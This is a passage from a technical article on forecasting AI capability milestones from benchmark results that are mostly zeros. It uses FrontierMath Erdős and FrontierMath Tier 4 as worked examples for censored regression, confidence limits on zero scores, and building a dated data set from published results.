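# Forecasting rare AI capability milestones from benchmark records that are mostly zeros

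## What is forecast, and why the record is mostly zeros

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes. On a benchmark of moderate difficulty, each new system adds a point to a rising curve, and the forecaster has to decide how the curve continues. On some benchmarks, all but one or two systems score zero, so the forecaster has little trend to extend. Statisticians have tools for this kind of data, mostly from economics and medicine, but how well they carry over to AI is a fairly open question.

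A recent example is FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organisation Epoch AI launched on 1 September 2026. It contains 68 mathematical conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report the launch results for five systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each system made one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, a score of 2.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored zero.

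### Why most systems score zero

Much of this is by design. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 for their difficulty and interest from 652 that were still open. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The benchmark also gives no credit for a partial proof, or for a correct argument that the system fails to write out in Lean. Writing the Lean version can be a huge task. When an OpenAI system settled a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages and the later Lean version to 1.2 million lines. The smallest score above zero is one conjecture in 68, or about 1.5%, so the record doesn't show any ability short of that.

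The result also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because doing so cost $405. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, the same system resolved five of the 68 at least once. Every zero in the record was obtained under a particular elicitation, which is forecasters' term for the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget used to get a model's best result.

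Zero is the floor of this benchmark, meaning the lowest score it can record, and two systems on the floor need not be equally good. Tier 4 of the older FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard problems with known answers, makes this plain. On that tier Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On FrontierMath Erdős both scored zero. (Tier 4 is also a warning about speed. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on it.)

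Statisticians handle such hidden differences with a latent score, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes underlies the recorded score and that can fall below the floor. To illustrate, Fable 5 might have a latent score of −2% and GPT-5.5 one of −6%, but the benchmark would record 0% for both. A negative latent score expresses how far a system is from its first success, not how many conjectures it has solved.

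### Three different questions

A forecaster looking at the launch table might ask whether the next system will score above zero, and the answer is a probability. The forecaster might instead ask how high the next system will score, which calls for a probability for each possible score. A third question is by what date any developer, meaning an organisation that trains and releases AI models, will reach some threshold.

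The date question concerns the frontier result, which is the best score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. At launch it was 2.9%. A milestone is a dated, checkable result, such as the first score of at least 10%. On this benchmark, that means one system resolving seven conjectures in one official run. The conditions of one system and one run matter because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, records that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting any solver and any method.

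People do make forecasts of the last two kinds. For 2025, forecasters predicted the year's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% and an outcome of 81%. Some forecasters had reasoned that the best score was already 72%, and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly toward the maximum once they are on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. A forecaster whose record is four zeros and a 2.9% can't reason this way, because they don't know where the steep part is.

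Date forecasts have a related problem, even with much richer data. The evaluation organisation METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to those ratings. All four match the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Answering one question does not settle the others. If the next system has an independent 3% chance of resolving each conjecture, it has an 87% chance of scoring above zero but less than a 1% chance of reaching 10%. The answer to the date question also depends on how often developers release systems and how many developers are trying.

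### What goes wrong with a straight line

The obvious first step is to plot scores against time, or against some measure of general capability, and fit a straight line. The standard method is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

Three of the five launch systems have a published rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. A least-squares line through their three Erdős scores rises by about 0.74 percentage points per index point. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible score of −0.5% and reaches 10% at an index value of about 176. The 176 is unreliable because the fit treats both zeros as exact measurements of ability, when either system could have been close to a first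 success or nowhere near it. Dropping the zeros doesn't help, because a line of any slope can pass through the one remaining point.

More data would not fix this. Suppose developers release two systems in each of six successive quarters, numbered 0 to 5. The average latent score starts at −9% and rises by 3 points a quarter. In every quarter, one system's latent score is 4 points above the average and the other's is 4 points below. Seven of the twelve latent scores are negative, so the benchmark records them as zeros. The five positive scores are 1%, 4%, 7%, 10% and 2%.

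| Fit to the invented data | Slope, points per quarter | Quarter in which the line reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True latent average | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Least squares, zeros kept | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Least squares, zeros dropped | 1.6 | 7.1 |

Both fitted lines are too flat, and both give a date that is too late. When the zeros are kept, the long row of points at zero flattens the line. When they are dropped, selection flattens it, because the only quarter 2 system left in the data is the one that scored above its average, while both quarter 5 systems remain. This makes the early quarters look better than they were.

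Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, a survey of regression methods for data with a floor, derives both biases. Write m for the true latent average at some date and σ for the spread of latent scores around it, and suppose that the spread follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The average of the positive scores alone is then

m + σ·λ(m/σ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z),

with φ the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ the area under the curve to the left of z. The second term is the distortion. It is always positive, and it is largest where m is lowest, so a line through the positive scores starts too high and climbs too slowly.

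Amemiya also reports how large the biases get in big samples when the predictors are normally distributed. William Greene showed that if a fit keeps the zeros, the estimated slope approaches the true slope multiplied by the share of observations above the floor. With five positives in twelve, a slope of 3 would become 1.25, and the invented example comes close to this. Arthur Goldberger showed that if a fit drops the zeros, all the slopes shrink towards zero by a common factor.

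Greene's result can be used in reverse to correct the fitted slope, by dividing it by the share of positive scores. Amemiya advises against relying on this correction without knowing how it behaves when the predictors are not normal, and release dates and capability ratings have no particular reason to be normal. In Goldberger's own counterexample, for the case with the zeros dropped, two true slopes of 1 come out as about 1.11 and 0.89, so one estimate is too steep. These econometric results apply to benchmark scores only as far as the latent-score picture does.

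### How little a zero rules out

The usual error bar makes a score of zero look more precise than it is. For a system that solves a fraction p of n problems, the textbook standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is about 2 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, but zero for the other four systems, which scored zero, as though their true success rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise this formula for small AI benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals of this type that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

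If a system has the same chance p of resolving each conjecture, and its attempts are independent, the probability that it fails at all 68 is (1 − p)^68. This probability of the observed data, as a function of the unknown p, is called the likelihood. It is highest at p = 0 and falls as p grows. The exact upper limit at 95% one-sided confidence is the value of p at which the likelihood has dropped to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula for this limit, 1 − α^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. With α = 0.05 and n = 68, the limit is 4.3%.

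So each of the four zeros is compatible with a true success rate above the 2.9% that GPT-6 Astra scored. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

| True chance per conjecture | Chance of scoring zero | Chance of scoring at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 53% |

The conjectures are not fully independent or equally difficult, as the 4.3% limit assumes them to be, though the two errors partly offset each other. The 68 conjectures cover only 65 distinct problems, seven of which concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). Counting those seven as one leaves 59 units and raises the limit to just under 5%. The conjectures also differ a great deal in difficulty. For a given average success rate, a mixture of easy and hard problems is less likely to produce no successes than 68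 equally hard ones, so 4.3% is cautious in this respect.

The launch scores alone are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better at these problems than a system that scored zero. Suppose the two systems were equally able, and two successes fell at random among their 136 combined attempts. The probability that both would belong to GPT-6 Astra is 68/136 × 67/135, or about 0.25. This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, and it is well above the usual thresholds for significance. Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too conservative with small samples and prefer a Bayesian calculation. Their method, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally plausible, gives an 88% probability that GPT-6 Astra has the higher rate.

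The repeated attempts are stronger evidence than either number. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of its two conjectures in all six completed attempts and the other in all four, counting attempts outside the benchmark's rules, so those two successes were not luck. It is unclear whether the other systems would also succeed occasionally if they had as many tries.

### Statistical models that allow for the floor

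Several families of statistical model avoid the straight line's mistake, and they differ mainly in what they take a zero to be.

- A Tobit model is a regression that treats each zero as a latent score censored at the floor, where censoring means knowing only that a value lies beyond a limit. The economist James Tobin introduced it in 1958 for household spending on durable goods, which is zero for many households.
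- A hurdle model has two parts, with one equation for whether a score is above zero and another for its size if it is.
- A zero-inflated model assumes that some zeros come from a group that could never score, while the rest arise by chance.
- A count model works with the number of problems solved, such as 2 out of 68, and not with a percentage on a continuous scale.
- A waiting-time model describes how long a milestone takes to arrive, through its hazard, which is the rate at which a milestone is reached given that it has not been reached yet.

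The choice between a Tobit model and a hurdle model can matter a lot. *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data* (2026), a medical statistics paper, simulates data in which a separate process produces extra zeros. The hurdle model recovered the true values well, but the Tobit model exaggerated the effect of time, which is what a forecaster wants to estimate.

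No published forecast of frontier AI capabilities appears to have used either the Tobit or the hurdle form. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit one by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which puts all the models on a single capability scale. They acknowledge that their estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores there are near zero, on the flat bottom of the curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also use an S-shaped curve, but fit it to the upper range of scores that systems achieve with a given amount of training computation.

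Researchers have applied hurdle models to AI data in at least one other setting. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) uses one to study gaps in how AI search tools credit their sources, where most answers have no gap. The paper describes existing products and does not forecast capabilities, so the evidence on how Tobit and hurdle models perform still comes almost entirely from econometrics and medicine.

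## Building the data set from published results

All of these forecasting models start from a table with one row for each test of an AI system on a benchmark. When nearly every score is zero, one decision about how to code a result can matter more than the choice of forecasting model. For example, if Adamczewski and Bloom had counted the $405 disproof, the best launch score on FrontierMath Erdős would have been 4.4% instead of 2.9%.

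### One row per test

Each row needs the system's name, its developer, the relevant dates, the benchmark and its version, the number of problems attempted, the number solved, the elicitation, and the tester's name.

Counts are better than percentages because a percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems. The system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), solved none of them. That result and the zeros on FrontierMath Erdős are both 0%, but by the formula used earlier, the true success rate could be as high as 26% on First Proof and only 4.3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

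Each result has up to three dates to record: when the developer released the system, when the test took place, and when the result became public. They don't always come in that order. For example, Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The data set should use the publication date for a milestone, because outsiders could not have checked the result earlier.

Elicitation usually takes the most work. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token budget tenfold (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) because models were exceeding the old limit more often. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The other systems kept their scores from the smaller budget, so a comparison across that date mixes the effects of better models and bigger budgets, and probably makes progress look too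 fast.

Testers can also access systems in different ways. Three of the systems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had no programming interface (API) at the time, so staff typed the problems into the developers' web apps, with web search switched on, and graded the answers by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems when Epoch AI ran it by hand through the ChatGPT website, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

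Even in the FrontierMath Erdős launch table, the one non-zero row, for GPT-6 Astra, has a slightly different elicitation from the four zeros. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the testing software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and counted only the solutions that cost less than $300. They could not correct the budget display, which had shown the system more money than it had left, and they acknowledge that the system might have worked differently with the true figure.

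Many systems have several results on the same benchmark, from different reasoning settings or repeated runs. According to its *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI keeps the highest result for its capability index. This is a reasonable way to measure a system at its best, but a zero then means that every run scored zero. If a system has a 1% chance of solving each conjecture, its chance of scoring zero on FrontierMath Erdős falls from 50% with one run to 13% with the best of three independent runs. It is safer to record every run in its own row, and to choose the rule for picking among them before looking at the scores.

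Four rows might look like this:

| System and developer | Benchmark | Date | Attempted | Solved | Elicitation | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release (OpenAI) | FrontierMath Erdős | 1 September 2026 | 68 | 2 | One attempt each, $300, 72 hours; budget display wrong | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | FrontierMath Erdős | 1 September 2026 | 68 | 0 | One attempt each, $300, 72 hours | Epoch AI |
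| System built on Kimi K3 (model by Moonshot AI) | First Proof, third batch | 14 October 2026 | 10 | 0 | 24 hours, about $2,000 in total | First Proof |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1 | July 2025 (test) | 48 | 1 | API errors on 8 problems | Epoch AI, paid by xAI |

Who ran the test matters because developers' results can differ from those of outside testers. OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores did not match Epoch AI's, possibly because OpenAI used stronger tools, more computation or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

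### What a zero or a blank can mean

Published results may lack a success for at least four reasons: the system tried and failed, nobody tested it, the developer tested it but did not report the failure, or the test itself went wrong.

These cases need different treatment in the likelihood, which is the product of one factor per row. As before, p is the system's chance of solving each problem and n is the number of problems. We use r for the probability that a developer publishes a zero. We assume for now that developers publish all their successes and that attempts are independent.

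| What happened | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The system attempted n problems and solved none | (1 − p)^n |
| Nobody tested the system | 1 |
| The developer is known to have run the test, but published nothing | (1 − r)(1 − p)^n |
| Technical faults spoiled k of the n attempts, and the rest failed | (1 − p)^(n − k) |

An untested system contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood, so it can be left out of the fit. Entering it as a zero would be a serious mistake, because on a 68-problem benchmark a false zero multiplies the likelihood of a 5% success rate by 0.03.

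Leaving an untested system out of the data set is safe only if, after accounting for predictors such as release date, the decision to test didn't depend on the score the system would have got. If testers pick the systems that rank highest on a general capability index, and the model includes that index as a predictor, the omission causes no bias. But if developers request an official test only after succeeding in private, the recorded results will overstate how well similar systems perform, and the forecaster also has to model the decision to test.

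If a developer publishes every success, a missing result from a test it is known to have run counts as a zero, just like a published one. In practice, developers withhold successes too. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed on a podcast that the company has unpublished breakthroughs. A missing result from such a developer is much harder to interpret because it could be a failure or an unpublished success.

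The forecaster usually doesn't know how many tests went unreported, and so has to calculate the probability of each published score given that it was publishable. If a developer publishes only successes, the forecaster divides the probability of the score by 1 − (1 − p)^n, the probability of at least one success in n attempts that each succeed with probability p.

The correction can be large. For a score of 2 out of 68, the best-fitting p falls from 2.9% to 2.4%. For 1 out of 68, it falls from 1.5% to zero, because when successes are extremely rare, a publishable result usually has exactly one. For an announcement about a single problem, the factor is p/p, which is 1 whatever p is, so the announcement shows that success is possible but gives no information about the success rate.

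**Faulty tests.** In Grok 4's row, for example, API errors hit 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI scored those attempts anyway, generally as wrong. The official score was one problem solved, or 2%. Dropping the eight gives 1 out of 40, or 2.5%. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Dropping them assumes that they were no harder than the others, which is questionable because harder problems tend to need longer requests, which have more time to fail.

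Epoch AI handled a later case better. When API errors were frequent with DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI drew 100 random problems from the easier tiers and retried each one until the run finished. The smaller sample widens the error bar but avoids counting API errors as failed attempts.

Graders also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 to one Tier 4 problem. On a benchmark where most scores are zero, such an error could hide the first success. If the forecaster suspects that a whole test was broken but can't confirm it, they can assign that possibility a probability f and use f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^n as the probability of seeing no successes in n attempts. This has the same form as a zero-inflated model, with broken tests in place of systems that could never score.

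### Announced successes and unannounced failures

Withheld failures are a particular problem in mathematics, where many of the most striking AI results have come from developers' announcements rather than benchmarks. Terence Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom, who quote him, describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator.

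In January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at the Erdős problems, which provides a rough denominator for calculating a success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives a rate of 1 to 2%, with the successes clustered on easier problems. A forecaster who had followed only the news would have seen the solved problems but none of the failures.

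OpenAI gave partial information about attempts as well as successes in October 2026, when it released an unreleased model's solutions to at least 372 mathematical problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the number of problems posed to the model at 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9%. That rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 1–2%, because the problems were different. OpenAI did not release the list of failures, so nobody outside the company can work out how success depended on difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the failures.

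Even the list of 4,000 questions may not be fixed. Some of the solved questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with them itself. A system that helps choose its own problems can have a high success rate without being good at problems that people choose.

This matters for FrontierMath Erdős because the October release included solutions to many of its 68 conjectures. A row for OpenAI's unreleased model can't be filled in, because we don't know how many of the 68 OpenAI attempted or how many times it tried each one. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. The web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark lists solutions in three groups: official benchmark runs, Epoch AI's other attempts, and outside solutions. A forecast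 of official scores should count only the official runs. Outside solutions can go in a separate column, as evidence that a conjecture is solvable.

Reported costs have the same selection bias. For ten results announced in August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Total spending can be far higher than the cost of the successes, as the fuller accounts from FrontierMath Erdős show. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures it solved add up to about $1,600, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all the attempts, including 172 failed ones at conjectures it never solved.

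Some announcements can't yet count as results. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A sensible entry would record the announcement date, mark the result as pending, and leave the date of checkable success blank. Entries may also need to be reversed. Within two days of the big October release, experts found a significant error that led to the withdrawal of three papers.

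### How well the public record fits together

A forecaster also needs predictors, such as the computation used to train each system, and the data on these are also incomplete. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data. The audit has a cutoff date of 12 August 2026 and covers 62 systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight), 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events.

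Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Another 36 have only the computation estimate, and 19 have only the time horizon. No open-weight system in the sample has a time horizon, and no closed system released in 2026 has a computation estimate. A regression of time horizon on computation would have to drop 55 of the 62 rows, including all the newest closed systems. Costa warns against filling in the missing values as if they were missing at random, because the gaps reflect what developers choose to disclose.

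The audit also found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events (73%) came from a single METR measurement programme. The measurements are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so their errors may well be correlated. A later section discusses this kind of dependence.

Costa then checked whether scores survive a change of benchmark version. METR had rated seven of the systems under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the ratings:

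log₂(new rating) = α + β·log₂(old rating)

The estimated slope, β, was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A forecaster could convert old ratings to new ones by multiplying by a constant only if β were 1. At the estimated slope, a doubling under version 1.0 corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase under version 1.1, so the same series of systems seems to improve about 21% faster on a log scale.

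This is suggestive, but seven systems are very few. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% departure with the same probability would take about 31 shared systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. The fit also treats the old ratings as exact.

Costa chose the 62 systems for their importance and their relevance to the planned analysis, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. "Seven of 62" therefore applies to this data set, not to all frontier systems. The audit also covers only public evidence. Developers may have much fuller records, but outside forecasters can't use them.

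Ratings can change even when the version number stays the same. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical fit, which lowered recent systems' time horizons by up to 20% without any new tests. Ratings downloaded in February would therefore differ from those downloaded in April for the same systems.

### The FrontierMath correction

The largest revision to the records used here came from errors in the FrontierMath problems. After second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. On 11 May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Version 2, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 problems corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, leaving 43 of the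 original 50. Of these, 41 are private and count towards the published scores.

A system can't normally get credit for a problem with a wrong reference answer. Epoch AI puts the version 1 error rate at 40% for Tier 4, so the highest score a perfect system could expect was about 60%. It rescales old scores to allow for this, and also rescales multiple-choice benchmarks to allow for guessing. Both adjustments fit in one formula:

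adjusted score = (s − g) / (c − g),

where s is the raw score, g is the score expected from random guessing and c is the highest reachable score. On Tier 4, g is close to zero, because systems have to produce an answer and not pick one from a list. With c at 60%, a raw score of 38% becomes 38/60, or about 63%. The system looked as if it had most of the benchmark still ahead of it, but it had already solved nearly two thirds of the problems it could solve.

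(The 38% is an illustration for Tier 4. Gemini 3 Pro did score 38% on version 1 of the easier Tiers 1–3, where the error rate was 43%, and there the adjusted score is 67%.)

A score of zero stays zero under this formula, but it becomes weaker evidence. Zero out of 48 puts the true success rate below 6.1% at 95% confidence. If 19 of the 48 problems were faulty, only 29 count, and the limit rises to 9.8%. A forecaster should therefore correct the number of problems as well as the percentage, or the fit will give old zeros too much weight.

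Rescaling assumes that systems always fail on faulty problems, and that the sound problems are about as hard as the faulty ones would have been without their errors. Either assumption can be wrong. If a system scored 65% on version 1 of Tier 4, its adjusted score would be an impossible 108%. The guessing adjustment can also produce scores below zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 22% becomes −4%, which reflects only bad luck in guessing and isn't a latent score. Retesting a system on the corrected problems is better than any formula, and Epoch AI uses only the version 2 score for a system that has scores on both versions.

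An unnoticed ceiling on scores can also be mistaken for difficulty. Before the correction, Epoch AI pooled all its model runs and found that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that this share would level off below 70% even if all those models were run repeatedly. Since 42% of the problems had errors, only about 58% were sound. The close match between 57% and 58% may be partly a coincidence, but faulty problems probably explain much of the plateau.

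Joining scores from the two versions without adjustment would create a false jump. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), version 2 left the ranking of models much the same but raised scores across the board. A system that scores 88% on version 2 of Tier 4, as Claude Fable 5 did, would be expected to score only about 53% on version 1. The change also affects milestones, because a score of 50% on version 1 meant solving about 83% of the sound problems, and a score of 70% was practically out of reach. A waiting-time model fitted to the 70% milestone would have treated the long wait as evidence of slow progress.

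FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, may change in a similar way for a different reason. Once proofs of its conjectures enter the training data of new models, Epoch AI can drop those conjectures and compare all models on the rest. As of 29 October 2026 this wasn't yet necessary, because every tested model's published knowledge cutoff came before any of the solutions. But if Epoch AI removed all 17 conjectures solved by that date, 51 would remain, and GPT-6 Astra's launch score would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, leaving only zeros in the launch record.

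### A checklist for freezing and dating the data

1. Set a cutoff date, save a copy of every source page, and note when you retrieved it. The list of solved FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, for instance, was 25 days old when Epoch AI's page was retrieved on 23 November 2026.
2. Write down which systems and benchmarks qualify before looking at their scores, and list the known omissions.
3. Record the release, test and publication dates separately. If a source gives only a month, keep the month and don't invent a day.
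4. Store the raw counts, and put rescaled scores in a separate column next to the error and guessing rates behind them.
5. Give each benchmark version its own label, and join two versions only through systems that took both or through a stated adjustment.
6. Use different codes for tested zeros, untested systems, withheld results, pending results and faulty tests. Never leave a blank to stand for all of them.
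7. Add corrections as new, dated entries and keep the old ones. A test of how well a forecast would have done in March 2026 should use the 1-in-20 error rate that people believed then, and not the 42% that Epoch AI reported in June.
8. State each milestone with its benchmark version, its elicitation and the organisation whose result will settle it, and decide in advance what happens if that organisation changes the problems.

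## Censored regression: treating a zero as a score below the floor

Once the data are frozen, the forecaster needs a model that uses the zeros without treating them as exact measurements. The oldest such model is the Tobit model, which James Tobin published in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (*Econometrica*, Volume 26, Issue 1, 1958). According to Amemiya, Tobin had data on 735 households and wanted to relate the share of income each household spent on durable goods to its liquid savings and the age of its head.

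Amemiya explains zero spending by supposing that each household has an amount it would like to spend. If that amount is less than the price of the cheapest item, the household buys nothing, and its recorded spending is zero whether it fell short by a little or a lot. A benchmark works in much the same way, because a model that can't solve at least one whole problem scores zero however close it came.

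For a system released at time t, in years, the model is

y* = a + b·t + e

y = max(0, y*)

Here y* is the latent score and y is the recorded score. The latent average starts at a and rises by b points a year. The error e is the difference between a system's latent score and the average for its date, and is assumed to be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A capability index can replace the date or be added as a second predictor.

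### The likelihood

At a system's release date, the latent average is m = a + b·t. The system scores zero if its latent score is at or below zero, which happens when e is −m or lower. This has probability Φ(−m/σ), or equivalently 1 − Φ(m/σ).

A positive score y gives more information, because it fixes the error at exactly y − m. A continuous variable has no chance of hitting any exact value, so this row contributes the height of the normal curve at that point, (1/σ)·φ((y − m)/σ). If the errors are independent, the likelihood is the product of the two kinds of term:

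L = ∏ over zeros [1 − Φ(mᵢ/σ)] × ∏ over positive scores [(1/σ)·φ((yᵢ − mᵢ)/σ)]

Fitting the model means finding the a, b and σ that make L as large as possible. Amemiya reports a useful result by Randall Olsen: if the search works with a/σ, b/σ and 1/σ, the log of the likelihood has no false peaks, so a standard search routine can't get stuck on one. There does have to be a peak, though, and the FrontierMath Erdős launch record, with its single positive score, doesn't provide one. (*Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) proves a related result for Bayesian fits with uninformative priors, which need at least two positive scores.)

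Another fitting method, the EM algorithm, makes it easier to see how the fit treats the zeros. It starts from a trial line and replaces each zero with the latent score expected under that line, given that the score is at or below the floor. It then fits a new line to the completed data by least squares, re-estimates σ with an allowance for the uncertainty in the filled-in scores, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

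Suppose σ is 4 points. If the trial line puts the latent average at −4% on some date, a zero from that date becomes −5.2%, which is close to the line and barely moves it. If the line puts the average at 8%, a zero becomes −1.5%, which is 9.5 points below the line and pulls it down sharply. Least squares treats both zeros as scores of exactly 0%, so the early one wrongly pulls the line up.

For the twelve invented results from earlier, the Tobit fit gives a slope of 2.9 points a quarter, close to the true 3.0, while least squares gave 1.2 and 1.6. The Tobit fit's error standard deviation is 4.0, and its line reaches 10% at quarter 6.4, close to the true 6.3. This is an easy test because the invented scores follow one straight latent trend with a constant spread, as the model assumes.

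### From the fitted trend to a forecast

With a, b and σ in hand, the forecaster can calculate three things for a system released at any date:

- the chance of a score above zero, P(Y > 0) = Φ(m/σ)
- the chance of reaching a threshold c above zero, P(Y ≥ c) = 1 − Φ((c − m)/σ)
- the expected recorded score, E[Y] = m·Φ(m/σ) + σ·φ(m/σ)

The last formula is the average of the positive scores, m + σ·λ(m/σ), multiplied by the chance of scoring above zero.

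As an illustration with invented values, let a = −8, b = 8 points a year and σ = 4.

| Years from start | Latent average | Chance of scoring above 0 | Chance of at least 10% | Expected recorded score | Its rate of rise, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8% | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −4% | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.006 | 1.6% | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 0.84 | 0.07 | 4.3% | 6.7 |
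| 2 | 8% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 8.0% | 7.8 |

The latent average rises by 8 points a year throughout, but at half a year the expected recorded score is rising by only 1.3 points a year. This rate is b·Φ(m/σ), the latent slope multiplied by the chance of scoring above zero. About four fifths of the 1.3 comes from more systems scoring above zero, and the rest from higher scores among the systems above zero. Someone watching the average recorded score would see slow progress followed by a sharp acceleration, although the underlying trend had not changed.

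The two slopes are easy to mix up when reading software output. According to the documentation for the Tobit routine in the statistics package *QuantileMix* (2026), the reported effect is a change in the latent mean, not in the mean of the recorded values. In this example, a forecaster who read b = 8 as the expected rise in recorded scores over the next year would be too optimistic at the start, because the expected score rises only from 0.03% to 1.6% in the first year.

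The probabilities in the table are for a single system released on that date, not for the frontier result. They are also calculated as if a, b and σ were known, although these values are always uncertain.

### One trend for leaving zero and for rising afterwards

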